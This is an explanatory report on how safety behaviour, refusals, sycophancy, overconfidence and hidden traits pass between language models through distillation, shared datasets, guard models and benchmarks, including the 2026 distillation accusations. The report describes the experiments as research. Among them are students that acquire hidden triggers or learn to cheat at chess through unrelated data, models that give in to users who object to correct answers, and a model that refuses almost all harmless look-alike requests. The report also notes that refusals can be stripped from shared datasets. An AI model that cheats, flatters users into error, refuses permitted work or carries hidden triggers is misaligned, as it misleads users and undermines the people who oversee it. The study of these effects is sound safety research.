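In early 2023 several groups announced that cheap models trained on ChatGPT's answers nearly matched ChatGPT. To test this, Gudibande and colleagues trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, mostly conversations that users had posted online. About 70 paid raters compared the imitations with ChatGPT on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated roughly 70% of the best imitation's answers at least as good as ChatGPT's.

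But the 13-billion-parameter model did worse on factual knowledge after imitating ChatGPT. Its score on Natural Questions, a set of questions about facts in Wikipedia, fell from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. The student models had copied ChatGPT's confident style without its knowledge, and raters without expertise missed the errors.

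Narrow imitation worked better. When Gudibande and colleagues trained the same model on 6,000 ChatGPT answers to questions like those in the test, its score rose to 27. The students also became less toxic and learned to decline requests much as ChatGPT did, apparently because the posted conversations included enough examples of ChatGPT declining. So even in 2023, refusals were easier to copy than facts. These models were small and weak by today's standards, so the experiment is limited evidence of how much ability a strong student can gain now, but the same difference between style and knowledge appears repeatedly in later work.

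### Refusals in distilled models

In January 2025 DeepSeek released six small models trained on about 800,000 examples prepared with its large R1 model. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) tested them for China Unicom, a telecoms company, in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*. One part of the test asked models to recognise risky content in multiple-choice questions, and the other gave them risky questions they should decline. Each cell below gives the result for an ordinary instruction-following model and then for the distilled model of the same family and size.

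| Family and size | Recognised risky content | Refused risky questions | Gave harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 51.5% → 54.4% | 59.0% → 59.0% | 15.8% → 7.1% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 70.0% → 66.5% | 64.2% → 60.5% | 7.1% → 3.0% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 69.2% → 76.5% | 60.7% → 59.4% | 3.7% → 3.0% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 91.6% → 81.9% | 63.9% → 59.4% | 0.0% → 1.3% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 87.7% → 82.1% | 63.7% → 62.9% | 0.0% → 0.9% |
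| Llama, 70 billion | 87.4% → 82.6% | 52.5% → 55.1% | 6.9% → 3.5% |

The table only partly supports Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that distillation generally harms safety, since four of the six distilled models gave fewer harmful answers. The comparison is also flawed because, according to DeepSeek, only the largest student started from an instruction-following model. The other five started from models without that training, so their rows compare two ways of training a model rather than one model before and after distillation. In the one true before-and-after comparison, the 70-billion-parameter student became worse at recognising risky content but refused slightly more often and gave half as many harmful answers.

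The other five refused nearly as often as models that Alibaba and Meta had trained to refuse. The five probably learned much of this from the distillation data. But a student model can't learn resistance that its teacher lacks, and testers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania got R1 itself to comply with all 50 harmful prompts they tried. Zhang and colleagues then trained all the models on about 50,000 further examples on safety and reasoning. The models' recognition of risky content rose by about 11 points overall without a notable loss of reasoning, so a developer that cares about the weakness can repair much of it with a fairly small amount of extra training.

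Distillation can also weaken a student's existing refusals. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) started with three small models that already refused harmful requests. They distilled a larger model of the same family into each, using about 15,000 harmless instructions and giving equal weight to matching the teacher's probabilities and predicting reference answers. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each student complied with on the test where it worsened most.

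| Student | Test | Before | After distillation | After distillation in plain text | After the same training without a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | HarmBench | 12.2 | 39.8 | 29.8 | 22.5 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 51.4 | 19.2 | 53.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | HarmBench | 17.7 | 30.8 | 17.8 | 31.9 |

The last column suggests that the teacher wasn't the main cause of the damage. Gemma and Qwen lost as much when they trained on the same instructions with no teacher, which fits the earlier finding that harmless fine-tuning can erode refusals. The teacher seemed to make things much worse only for Llama. Formatting mattered more than the teacher. Budathoki and colleagues found that training on text without the special markers that divide a chat into turns reduced the damage, and almost eliminated it for Qwen, though the students then gained less in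 usefulness.

A developer can avoid the problem by distilling refusals on purpose. *SafeSteer* (2026) describes a teacher altered so strongly towards safety that it refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. Its student learned the safety behaviour without learning to refuse everything. Refusals therefore transfer more reliably when that is the developer's aim than when it is distilling for some other purpose.

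### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also learn traits that the teacher's answers don't show. Cloud and colleagues found this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers, trained a student on them, and asked the student for its favourite animal. It named owls much more often than it had before the training.

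The effect depends on the teacher and student sharing a base model, meaning both were trained from the same original weights. A base model can link unrelated ideas by accident. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work by Zur and colleagues in which raising the probability of the word "owl" also raised that of the number "087". A student with the same accidental links will come to favour owls as it learns to produce the teacher's numbers, but a student with different weights has different links, so learning those numbers does not have this effect. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

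*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) showed that skills and behaviours, as well as tastes, can pass this way. A Qwen teacher was trained to count letters, and a Qwen student was then trained on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. In the best set-up, the student's counting accuracy rose from 27% to 60%. A Nemotron model from Nvidia, trained on answers from such a teacher, stayed at about 9%. In another experiment, students trained only on number lists learned to cheat at computer chess. They tried to cheat in 58% of games, against 11% for the model without this training.

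One test also measured how much it helps a student to see the teacher's probabilities. The teacher had a hidden habit of answering in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. Students that saw the probabilities picked up the habit from 90,000 number lists, while a student trained on the text alone needed 4.5 million lists and showed the habit less often.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, doubt that the effect matters much in practice. LoRA saves computing resources by freezing a model's weights and training a small addition to them. Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning disappeared when they trained all the weights, and usually when the test prompt differed from the training prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the opening instructions matched those in training, but in only 13% when the instructions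 were missing, compared with 9% before training. Dubiński and colleagues used LoRA throughout, so their results don't refute this objection.

If subliminal learning occurs outside the laboratory, it should mostly pass traits between models from one company, or between models that different companies have built on the same open weights. Claude doesn't share a base with DeepSeek's models, so traits can't pass between them this way.

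A related effect does cross between model families. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, made two versions of the same Qwen teacher, one that tended to accept a risk of harm to people to reach a business goal and one that tended to avoid it. Both answered the same science and reasoning questions, and Tang and Yen kept only correct answers, none of which involved harmful requests or refusals. They then trained student models from other families on these answers and gave the students business decisions to make.

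A student based on an older Qwen model avoided harm in 59% of cases after learning from the careful teacher and in 31% after learning from the careless one. For IBM's Granite model, the figures were 52% and 28%. The teachers were only 31 points apart, so most of the difference between them had passed to the students through ordinary training data. A good part of it came from about 2% of the tokens, at places where the two teachers would have chosen different words. Leaving those tokens out of the training closed 28% of the gap for the Qwen student and 64% for Granite, compared with leaving out random ones. Paraphrasing the answers did not remove the effect, and neither did later safety training.

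This complicates the coding example. A student trained only on code might still pick up some of the teacher's attitude to risk. There is little reason to expect it to pick up refusals too, since Tang and Yen found no consistent change in how often students complied with harmful requests. The effect on attitude to risk was weaker with a teacher from Mistral, and Granite barely responded to that teacher. Like the subliminal experiments, these used small additions to the weights, and nobody knows whether the effect would survive the full training of a large model.

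### Confidence without knowledge

Hallucination depends partly on calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model has 70% confidence in its answers, about 70% of them are right. It can hedge or decline to answer when its confidence is low, where an overconfident model would state a guess as fact.

Matching a teacher's probabilities should in principle preserve its uncertainty, but those probabilities may be overconfident to begin with. *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026) reports on a teacher that was 74.5% confident on average but only 44.7% accurate. A student that matched its probabilities was 48% confident and 26.6% accurate, so its confidence was still nearly twice its accuracy. A student trained instead on estimates drawn from the teacher's internal workings was 35.5% confident and 29.4% accurate.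 Those internal workings evidently contained better information about the teacher's uncertainty than its answers did, and an outsider who sees only the answers can't get at it.

A student model can become overconfident even if its teacher is well calibrated. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) examines a method in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher, which has extra information about the problem, scores every token. The teacher's confidence comes from that information, but the student learns to express the same confidence without it. Something similar happens whenever a large model teaches a small one, because the large model has learned more facts. The teacher may correctly give an answer that the student can only guess, and training on that answer teaches the student to guess confidently.

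*Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) examined prompts that student models had answered correctly before distillation and got wrong afterwards. One recurring cause was overconfidence that the teacher had acquired in reinforcement learning and passed on to the students, which then invented facts. Much less is known about models that carry out long tasks, where one wrong guess leads to others. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes the transfer of calibration to smaller agents as largely untested.

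Distillation can still reduce hallucination if the developer aims for that, as Gudibande and colleagues did by training narrowly on factual questions. Otherwise, the student tends to pick up the teacher's style faster than its accuracy.

### Sycophancy from neutral answers

Sycophancy passes to students even when no answer in the training data is sycophantic. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) traced it in OLMo 3, an open model whose developers published how they trained it. They asked the model 1,000 factual questions it could answer correctly, then had the user object, for example by insisting the answer was wrong. They counted how often the model gave up its correct answer.

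OLMo 3 gave in to objecting users 12% of the time before preference training and 32% afterwards. Preference training shows the student model two answers to each prompt and trains it to favour one. For about half the prompts, the preferred answer came from a large Qwen model and the rejected one from a tiny Qwen model. This is a sensible way to teach quality, because the large model nearly always writes better answers. But the large model was also 22.5 times as likely to give in to an objecting user, and the student learned this tendency as well.

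The data contained almost nothing that looked like sycophancy. Only 4% of the examples were conversations with more than one turn. A user corrected a fact in just 11, typically to ask for a reasonable update. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious examples hardly reduced the student's sycophancy, which depended instead on which models had written the answers. When Blank and colleagues trained on the Qwen pairs alone, the rate of sycophancy was 35%. When they swapped the labels, so that the student favoured the tiny model's answers, it fell to 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of teachers from three families, the ratio between the two teachers' rates of sycophancy explained about three quarters of the variation in the students' rates (R² = 0.76).

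Simply training the student to imitate all the preferred answers, from the large Qwen model and from others, raised sycophancy less than half as much as preference training did. Plain distillation is therefore less risky here, though it still carries some risk. Mixing teachers also helped. Tülu 3, a similar open model whose developers had drawn answers from many models, became slightly less sycophantic at the same stage.

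A company that uses a rival's strong model to supply preferred answers may import the model's sycophancy along with its quality, without realizing it. Few developers would think to check for this. Swapping the labels would not fix the problem, because it would teach the student to prefer bad answers.

### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of copying Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It alleged that the three had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, partly through resellers, to carry out more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

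| Developer | Exchanges alleged | What the prompts aimed at |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading other answers, and politically safe replies to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, vision, and agents that use tools and computers |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and agents that use tools |

Anthropic later told American senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). In September 2026, OpenAI, which had complained about DeepSeek in early 2025, accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). American agencies, including the National Security Agency, also accused six Chinese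 companies that month.

Public replies to the allegations have mostly disputed the motive behind them and the meaning of "distillation". *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a former head of research at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He called distillation a widely used technique and the allegations an attempt to hold China back. Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's request for comment. Anthropic agrees that distillation is common and often legitimate. It objects to false accounts and broken terms of service, which Tian's defence doesn't address.

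At least one Chinese company apparently wanted to avoid distilling rivals' models. Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, reports that ByteDance's founder barred his researchers from doing so and accepted slower progress as a result.

Outsiders can verify little of this. Anthropic says it identified the companies through internet addresses, details of the requests, shared payment methods and, in some cases, information from other firms. It also says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. The evidence is detailed, but the records belong to Anthropic, which competes with the accused companies and uses the case to argue for export controls on chips. The government's accusation makes the claims more credible, though agencies may have relied partly on the accusing companies' records.

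Even perfect records of the exchanges would not show whether a buyer used the answers for training, for testing its own model or for nothing. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures don't measure how much distillation contributes to China's AI industry. The number of exchanges also differs greatly between companies. DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 are under 1% of the February total and less than a fifth as many as the examples it used to train its small R1 models. That many exchanges could improve a particular skill, but they could hardly account for a whole frontier model.

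### Whether copied models lose their safeguards

Anthropic also argued that models built this way "lack necessary safeguards" and so spread dangerous abilities. The claim is partly right. Copying answers can't reproduce filters and account checks, which run outside the model. The alleged prompts were mainly about coding, reasoning and tools, so they would have drawn few refusals from Claude. A developer that took no safety measures of its own would end up with a capable model that rarely refused.

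But developers accused of copying can still train their models to refuse. In Mistral's tests, Moonshot's Kimi K3 refused far more malicious requests about cyberattacks than DeepSeek-V4-Pro did. If copying removed safeguards, we would expect Kimi K3 to refuse fewer, since Anthropic accuses Moonshot of more than 20 times as many exchanges with Claude as DeepSeek. The comparison is rough, because nobody outside the companies knows whether either model learned from Claude. Still, it suggests that a developer's own safety training matters more than how much it copied.

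Some copying could spread Claude's standards. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against set criteria, for use in reinforcement learning. If such grades covered safety, the student would learn Claude's judgement about which answers are acceptable, which it wouldn't learn from a collection of coding answers. Anthropic also alleges that DeepSeek had Claude rewrite politically sensitive material so that DeepSeek's own model could steer users away from it, which would be an example of a developer keeping a teacher's skill while replacing its norms.

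Distillation doesn't give a student model safeguards unless the developer asks for them, and it can weaken those the model already has. The danger comes from a fast gain in ability without an equal effort on safety, which can also happen to a developer that doesn't copy other developers' models.

### Models with unknown parents

Developers rarely say whose answers they trained on, which Chae and colleagues call a "hidden heritage problem". The model cards they studied seldom disclosed, in any standard way, the influence of other models through distillation, synthetic data or AI feedback. People who build on such a model can't tell whether the way it refuses requests came from its developer's decisions or from another company's model.

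This makes similarity between models hard to interpret. Suppose two rivals' chatbots decline medical questions in almost the same words. Their safety teams may have read the same research, or one may have studied the other's policy. Alternatively, one chatbot may have learned from the other's answers while its developer never considered medical questions. In that last case the behaviour has spread without the practice, which is roughly the reverse of decoupling. The behaviour may also be fragile, because the developer never chose it, doesn't test for it and could lose it by switching to a different teacher model.

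Shared arbitrary details are good evidence of copying between documents, but weaker evidence that one model was distilled from another. Even a chatbot that introduces itself by a rival's name may have picked that up from AI-written text on the web. If five models give the same wrong answer because they all learned it from one teacher model, a user may also mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

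Some developers do disclose which models they used in training. DeepSeek named its small R1 models after both the teacher and the base model, which is why Zhang and colleagues could compare them with those models. OLMo 3's developers published the names of the models that wrote its preferred and rejected answers. Without those names, Blank and colleagues could have measured OLMo 3's sycophancy but would have had great difficulty finding its source.

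### Closer on tone, less so on safety

Distillation can bring developers' defences against misuse closer together only in refusals, and only when the developer training the student wants it to. Refusals can pass from teacher to student with little extra effort if that developer includes harmful requests among its prompts. If it collects only useful skills, the student will probably approach the teacher's capabilities while its own safeguards stay the same or weaken. This widens the gap in misuse risk between the two developers, since a more capable model with the same safeguards is more dangerous.

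A student model quickly comes to sound like its teacher. Its accuracy improves more slowly, and its ability to identify questions it can't answer reliably may not improve at all. A developer that relied on distillation could therefore close much of the visible gap with a leading model while its own model still hallucinated more often.

Of all model failures, sycophancy seems the most likely to become similar across models through ordinary distillation without anyone intending it. This can make the student more sycophantic, because stronger models are often both better at most things and more likely to give in to the user. A student can also inherit a teacher's resistance to sycophancy, but developers choose teachers for their ability, and few publish how sycophantic those teachers are.

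## Shared datasets, filters and tests

A developer can learn from a rival's safety work without querying the rival's model, because companies, universities and nonprofits publish training examples, filters and tests that anyone can download. Developers who use the same ones may end up with models that refuse the same requests.

### How a safety dataset works

Many public safety datasets supply pairs of answers for preference training, with the better answer in each pair labelled. Suppose a user asks how to silence a neighbour's barking dog for good. The preferred answer suggests talking to the neighbour, keeping a record of the noise and complaining to the council. The rejected answer suggests hurting the dog. After training on thousands of such pairs, the model should help with the noise, refuse to help hurt the dog, and respond similarly to prompts it hasn't seen.

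Some developers first use the pairs to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score. *Tulu 3* (2024) sets out the mathematics. Let x be the prompt, a⁺ the preferred answer, a⁻ the rejected one and r the score. The loss for one pair is

−log σ( r(x, a⁺) − r(x, a⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If the reward model scores the preferred answer 2 and the rejected one 0.5, the loss is about 0.20. If it swaps the scores, the loss is about 1.70, and training raises the preferred answer's score relative to the rejected one's. The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly.

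Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the reward model. It replaces each score with

β · log [ π(a | x) / π₀(a | x) ]

Here π is the probability the model now gives to the answer, π₀ is the probability it gave before this training, and β is a setting the developer chooses. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. Since the formula measures change from each model's starting point, the same pairs can affect two developers' models differently.

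### From Anthropic to Peking University

Anthropic published one of the first large datasets of this kind, HH-RLHF, with about 160,000 examples. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how paid workers made it. For one part, they asked a model for help and chose the more helpful of two answers. For the other, they tried to make it misbehave and chose the more harmful answer, which served as the example to avoid. Anthropic discarded the weakest preferences and gave the rest equal weight, regardless of strength.

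Anthropic itself pointed out that because workers kept choosing the worse answer, the conversations in the second part gradually became more harmful. It believed this had made it harder to train a model to be both helpful and harmless, and advised others to have workers choose the better answer.

Researchers at Peking University built open datasets using prompts and a safety framework from Anthropic, a closed American developer. According to *Safer-Instruct* (2023), the prompts in their BeaverTails dataset came from Anthropic's attacks on its own models, and the answers came from Alpaca, a small open model. For a later dataset, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) sorts harm into 19 categories and three levels of severity. Minor harm needs no outside help to repair, moderate harm may need help from the government or professionals, and severe harm needs national or international resources. The levels draw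 on several sources, including film and game ratings and "especially" Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

### Ai2's data in Tülu 3 and OLMo 3

The best-documented reuse is at Ai2, an American nonprofit that publishes its models' training data as well as their weights. In 2024 it released two safety datasets, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak. The training part of WildGuardMix has 86,759 items, according to *WildGuard* (2024), and includes plain and disguised requests, some harmful and some harmless. *Trust The Typical* (2026) notes that GPT-4 labelled this part, while people labelled the test part. What counts as harmful in this open dataset therefore depends partly on OpenAI's model. WildJailbreak concentrates on disguised requests. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), the paper that introduced it, reports that training on WildJailbreak made a small model safer than training on other public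 safety datasets did.

Ai2 then used both datasets in Tülu 3, which it built on Meta's Llama 3.1. The fine-tuning data included 50,000 prompts from each, and 10,983 from CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model shouldn't simply fulfil. Ai2 used GPT-4o to rewrite the WildGuardMix answers because the originals came from a weaker model. After fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 93.1 out of 100 on six safety tests, compared with 74.7 when Ai2 left out the three datasets. Most of its other skills were about the same either way.

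This is strong evidence that public data can improve safety cheaply, but the gain against real attackers is probably smaller than 18 points. Two of the six tests come from the same projects as the training data. Ai2 removed training examples that closely matched test prompts, about 1% of each dataset, but the remaining examples may still resemble the tests in style. Some of the gain disappeared in later training, and the finished model scored 85.5.

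Ai2 reused the Tülu 3 safety prompts for two versions of OLMo 3, which it released in late 2025. The Think version reasons at length before answering, and the Instruct version answers directly. The table combines figures from *Tulu 3* and *Olmo 3* (2025), with safety scores taken right after fine-tuning.

| Model | Safety prompts | Share of fine-tuning prompts | Main source of safety answers | Safety average |
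|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, 8 billion | 110,983 | 11.8% | OpenAI models | 93.1 |
| OLMo 3 Think, 32 billion | 86,224 | 3.8% | DeepSeek R1 | 64.8 |
| OLMo 3.1 Instruct, 32 billion | 110,295 | 5.1% | OpenAI models | 92.1 |

The two OLMo models, Think and Instruct, were trained on largely the same safety prompts but scored 27 points apart. The most likely reason is that the answers to those prompts came from different models. A 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 scored 63.6 on the same tests, almost the same as Think. The comparison between the OLMo models isn't controlled, since Think also writes out its reasoning, and Ai2 trained Instruct on top of an already fine-tuned Think model. Longer reinforcement learning later raised Think's score to 83.6. Still, two developers could download the same list of dangerous questions and get very different safeguards from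 it, depending on which model they use to write the answers.

Of the three datasets, only CoCoNot has much to do with hallucination, because it includes questions that are incomplete or have no determinate answer. None of them targets sycophancy.

### AI-written text on the web

Developers can also share data by accident. Millions of people have posted chatbots' answers online, and programs that collect web pages for training pick them up. DeepSeek disclosed such a case in the supplement to its *Nature* paper on R1, which Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes. DeepSeek said it had trained R1's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers". It thought its model might have learned indirectly from other models this way, but denied deliberately including OpenAI's output in the last phase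 of that training.

The explanation is convenient for DeepSeek, which OpenAI had accused of distillation, and outsiders can't check it. Stanford CRFM gave the company no credit for disclosing how it acquired its data, which public datasets it used or the name of its web crawler. Still, the explanation is plausible, because people had been posting ChatGPT's answers online for two years by the time DeepSeek released the base model.

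Accidental copying probably spreads OpenAI's knowledge and style more than its safeguards, because people tend to post answers they found useful or funny, and plain refusals are rarely either. Anything DeepSeek's base model did pick up could also have reached OLMo 3 Think, since R1 was built on that base model and generated the safety answers used to train OLMo 3 Think.

Developers also remove the most obvious traces of this inheritance, so a model that never calls itself ChatGPT may still have learned from ChatGPT. Ai2 filtered out examples that mentioned other developers, and *Olmo 3* says that a heavily distilled model needs a lot of this work to keep its own identity.

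### Guard models

A developer can share a finished filter by publishing a guard model. Meta's Llama Guard reads a user's request or a chatbot's answer and labels it safe or unsafe, with a category of harm. IBM's Granite Guardian can also check whether the documents supplied with a question support the answer, which helps catch hallucinations. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a written policy along with the text it checks, so whoever runs it can change the rules without retraining the model.

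Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, for example, takes as input instructions, a safety policy, a list of categories and the conversation. It then labels the text safe, controversial or unsafe and assigns a category (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). When the text is a chatbot's answer, it also indicates whether the chatbot refused. Another version checks an answer token by token, so a service can stop it before it is complete.

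The Qwen team trained strict and loose models on different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, and gave an item the middle label, "controversial", when the models disagreed. A company can block controversial content or let it through, so two companies with the same filter can treat the same request differently.

Researchers usually report a guard's accuracy as an F1 score, which is high only if the guard catches most harmful text and raises few false alarms. *RealGuard* (2026), which introduces a competing guard, compared how well several earlier guards recognise harmful answers. The last column averages five tests, weighted by size.

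| Guard model | Developer | HarmBench | SafeRLHF | XSTest | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | Meta | 84.8 | 44.9 | 90.4 | 65.1 |
| Llama Guard 4, 12 billion | Meta | 81.9 | 43.7 | 89.0 | 64.4 |
| WildGuard | Ai2 | 86.0 | 64.1 | 94.7 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion, strict | Alibaba | 85.0 | 66.7 | 89.2 | 79.2 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion, strict | Alibaba | 87.1 | 70.9 | 92.1 | 81.3 |

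The guards score within about five points of each other on HarmBench but 27 points apart on SafeRLHF, the test from Peking University. Llama Guard may miss harm there, or Meta and the Peking researchers may define harm differently. The Qwen team thinks conflicting policies are a general problem for guard models, and its own results support this. The largest Qwen3Guard scored 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode on one test of harmful prompts, but did much better in strict mode on another.

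That also inflates Alibaba's headline figure, an average of 90.0 on English prompts, which uses whichever mode scored higher on each test. A company has to pick a mode before it knows what users will ask. With either mode used throughout, the average is about 86, roughly the same as WildGuard's 85.8.

Anyone who runs a chatbot can leave an open guard model switched off. But an honest company may gain more from an open guard model than from a closed service's filter, because it can see the model's probability scores and set its own cut-off. François and colleagues observe that some closed interfaces withhold these scores.

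A guard model can have a more lasting effect if a developer uses it in training, because the mitigation is then built into the chatbot's weights instead of added by the service that runs it. The Qwen team rewarded a chatbot for answers that Qwen3Guard judged safe and reports that the chatbot became much safer while staying about as helpful.

### Shared tests

Public tests can make models alike because developers train for what the tests measure. *Olmo 3* acknowledges this incentive in its discussion of AlpacaEval, a popular test of chat quality: "We're incentivized to maximize the benchmark—even if we don't like it". A small laboratory needs the attention a high score brings. The same incentive applies to safety scores when customers or ranking sites compare them.

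Ai2 repeatedly ran six safety tests on OLMo 3 during development. WildGuard graded the answers to all six, and its dataset also supplied one of the tests and some of the training prompts. If WildGuard misclassifies a certain kind of evasive answer as a refusal, a developer working this way could train its model to give such answers, and the model's score would rise.

A model's safety score can depend heavily on how its answers are graded. *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) measured how often the model LLaDA refused harmful prompts. A search for typical opening phrases counted refusals in 53.5% of the answers, while the grader WildGuard counted them in 97.5% of the same answers. Two developers can therefore report scores 44 points apart for identical behaviour. Sharing a grader removes that discrepancy, but every developer then inherits the grader's mistakes. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) uses Llama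 Guard to detect unsafe content and WildGuard to detect refusals, so its results don't depend on a single grader.

A model can also get a high average safety score while refusing too many harmless requests. Among the larger reasoning models in *Olmo 3*'s comparison, K2-V2 (unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2) had the highest safety average, 88.5. It resisted nearly all the disguised harmful requests in WildJailbreak's test, but answered only 5.7% of the harmless requests written to look like attacks. The average hid this because those requests counted for only half of one of the six tests.

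Ai2 kept four tests out of development to see whether the gains carried over to them. On StrongREJECT, which a different model grades, fine-tuned Instruct scored 95.5 and Think 75.9, so the difference between them isn't just an effect of WildGuard's grading. The finished Instruct model still had dangerous knowledge despite its refusals. It resisted 96% of HarmBench's harmful prompts, yet correctly answered about two thirds of multiple-choice questions on knowledge relevant to weapons.

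### What keeps models apart

Developers who share these materials may still have different safeguards, partly because datasets age. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) trains a Qwen3 model on HH-RLHF, which predates ChatGPT. Conversations from 2022 can still teach a model to refuse to write an insult or plan a burglary, but they are of little use for agents that control computers. Ai2 partly dealt with ageing by replacing answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with answers from GPT-4.1, although new answers don't add new kinds of attack.

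Language is another limit. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1's training included 12,000 questions on harmlessness, and that all questions at that stage were in Chinese or English. Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and dialects, but almost half of its training data is in Chinese or English. The Qwen team produced much of the rest by machine translation, which may keep a threat's meaning but lose the slang that a real user would write. Arabic accounts for under 5% of the data, yet *SalamahBench* (2026), which tests Arabic models by dialect, relies on Qwen3Guard.

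Every dataset also reflects its makers' judgement. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) explains that Anthropic did not define "harmful" for the people attacking its models because it considered the idea too subjective. The attackers' opinions then shaped the data that others built on. Qwen3Guard's category for politically sensitive topics covers deliberate falsehoods about governments, history or public figures. Chinese and American developers borrow each other's materials and remove the parts they dislike. Ai2, for example, removed reasoning that reflected "Chinese political values" from the data for OLMo 3.

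Developers can also remove the refusals from a shared dataset. Ai2's researchers did this with an older training mix to measure what safety data adds. Someone who wants a model that complies with harmful requests can do the same, and a guard model that labels refusals makes them easier to find.

### From open to closed developers

Bengio and colleagues, who describe borrowing in both directions, state that closed developers "frequently" adopt mitigations from open models, but they give no examples.

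The flow from closed to open developers is easy to document. Peking University used Anthropic's prompts, GPT-4 labelled WildGuardMix, and OpenAI's models wrote answers for Tülu 3 and OLMo 3. The best evidence of flow in the other direction concerns tests. Ai2 chose its four held-out tests because they were common in recent safety evaluations, citing publications by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI among its examples. But universities and nonprofits created most of these tests, so their use is evidence of closed developers borrowing from open research more than from rivals that publish weights.

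Customers can use some open tools to add safeguards when they use closed models, without the developer adopting anything. François and colleagues mention PAPILLON, which uses an open model to rewrite a request so that private details never reach the closed model.

Closed developers may also train on public safety data or copy the design of open guards, but outsiders would rarely find out. Ai2 lists its datasets and the number of prompts in each, while closed developers publish nothing comparable. If Anthropic had trained Claude on WildJailbreak, there might be no public trace of it. The publicly documented cases therefore probably understate how much closed developers borrow, but they can't establish that closed developers do so "frequently".

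## Why hallucination rates differ so much between developers

Open and closed developers can use nearly the same remedies against hallucination, but the leading closed developers get very different results. On the same test in autumn 2026, one of their models gave a wrong answer to 59% of the questions it failed to answer correctly, and another to 4%.

### Remedies and what a download includes

The most direct remedy is to train a model to say that it doesn't know. A developer can ask it thousands of questions, see which ones it gets wrong, and fine-tune it to decline those and answer the rest. The examples have to match what that particular model knows. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites research finding that fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts can reduce hallucination at first and then increase it. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) takes another approach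 and trains models to reason about their own uncertainty. Both methods change the model's weights, so anyone who downloads the model also gets the mitigation.

Search lets a model read sources before it answers, and citations let users check those sources. The search engine is separate from the model's weights, so people who download the weights get any training the model had in using search, but not the search engine itself. They can add their own and have a good reason to, whereas a criminal has no good reason to add a misuse filter. Publishing weights therefore weakens protection against hallucination much less than it weakens protection against misuse.

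A model that can search still needs the other remedies. Kalai and colleagues point out that when a search finds nothing useful, the model has to either guess or admit it doesn't know. A model also needs some knowledge to search well. If it doesn't recognise an acronym in the question, for example, it may look up the wrong thing.

Comparing a model's answers to the same question can also reveal hallucinations. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. A program that repeats each question and compares the answers would have caught this, but it multiplies the computation needed and misses any mistake that the model makes consistently. Anyone can use such a program with an open model. People who have the weights can also examine the model's internal activity, which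 contains clues to whether an answer is correct.

Developers can train some checking into the model itself. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in each of ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. Because this ability is in R1's weights, anyone who downloads the model gets it too.

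### Why guessing pays

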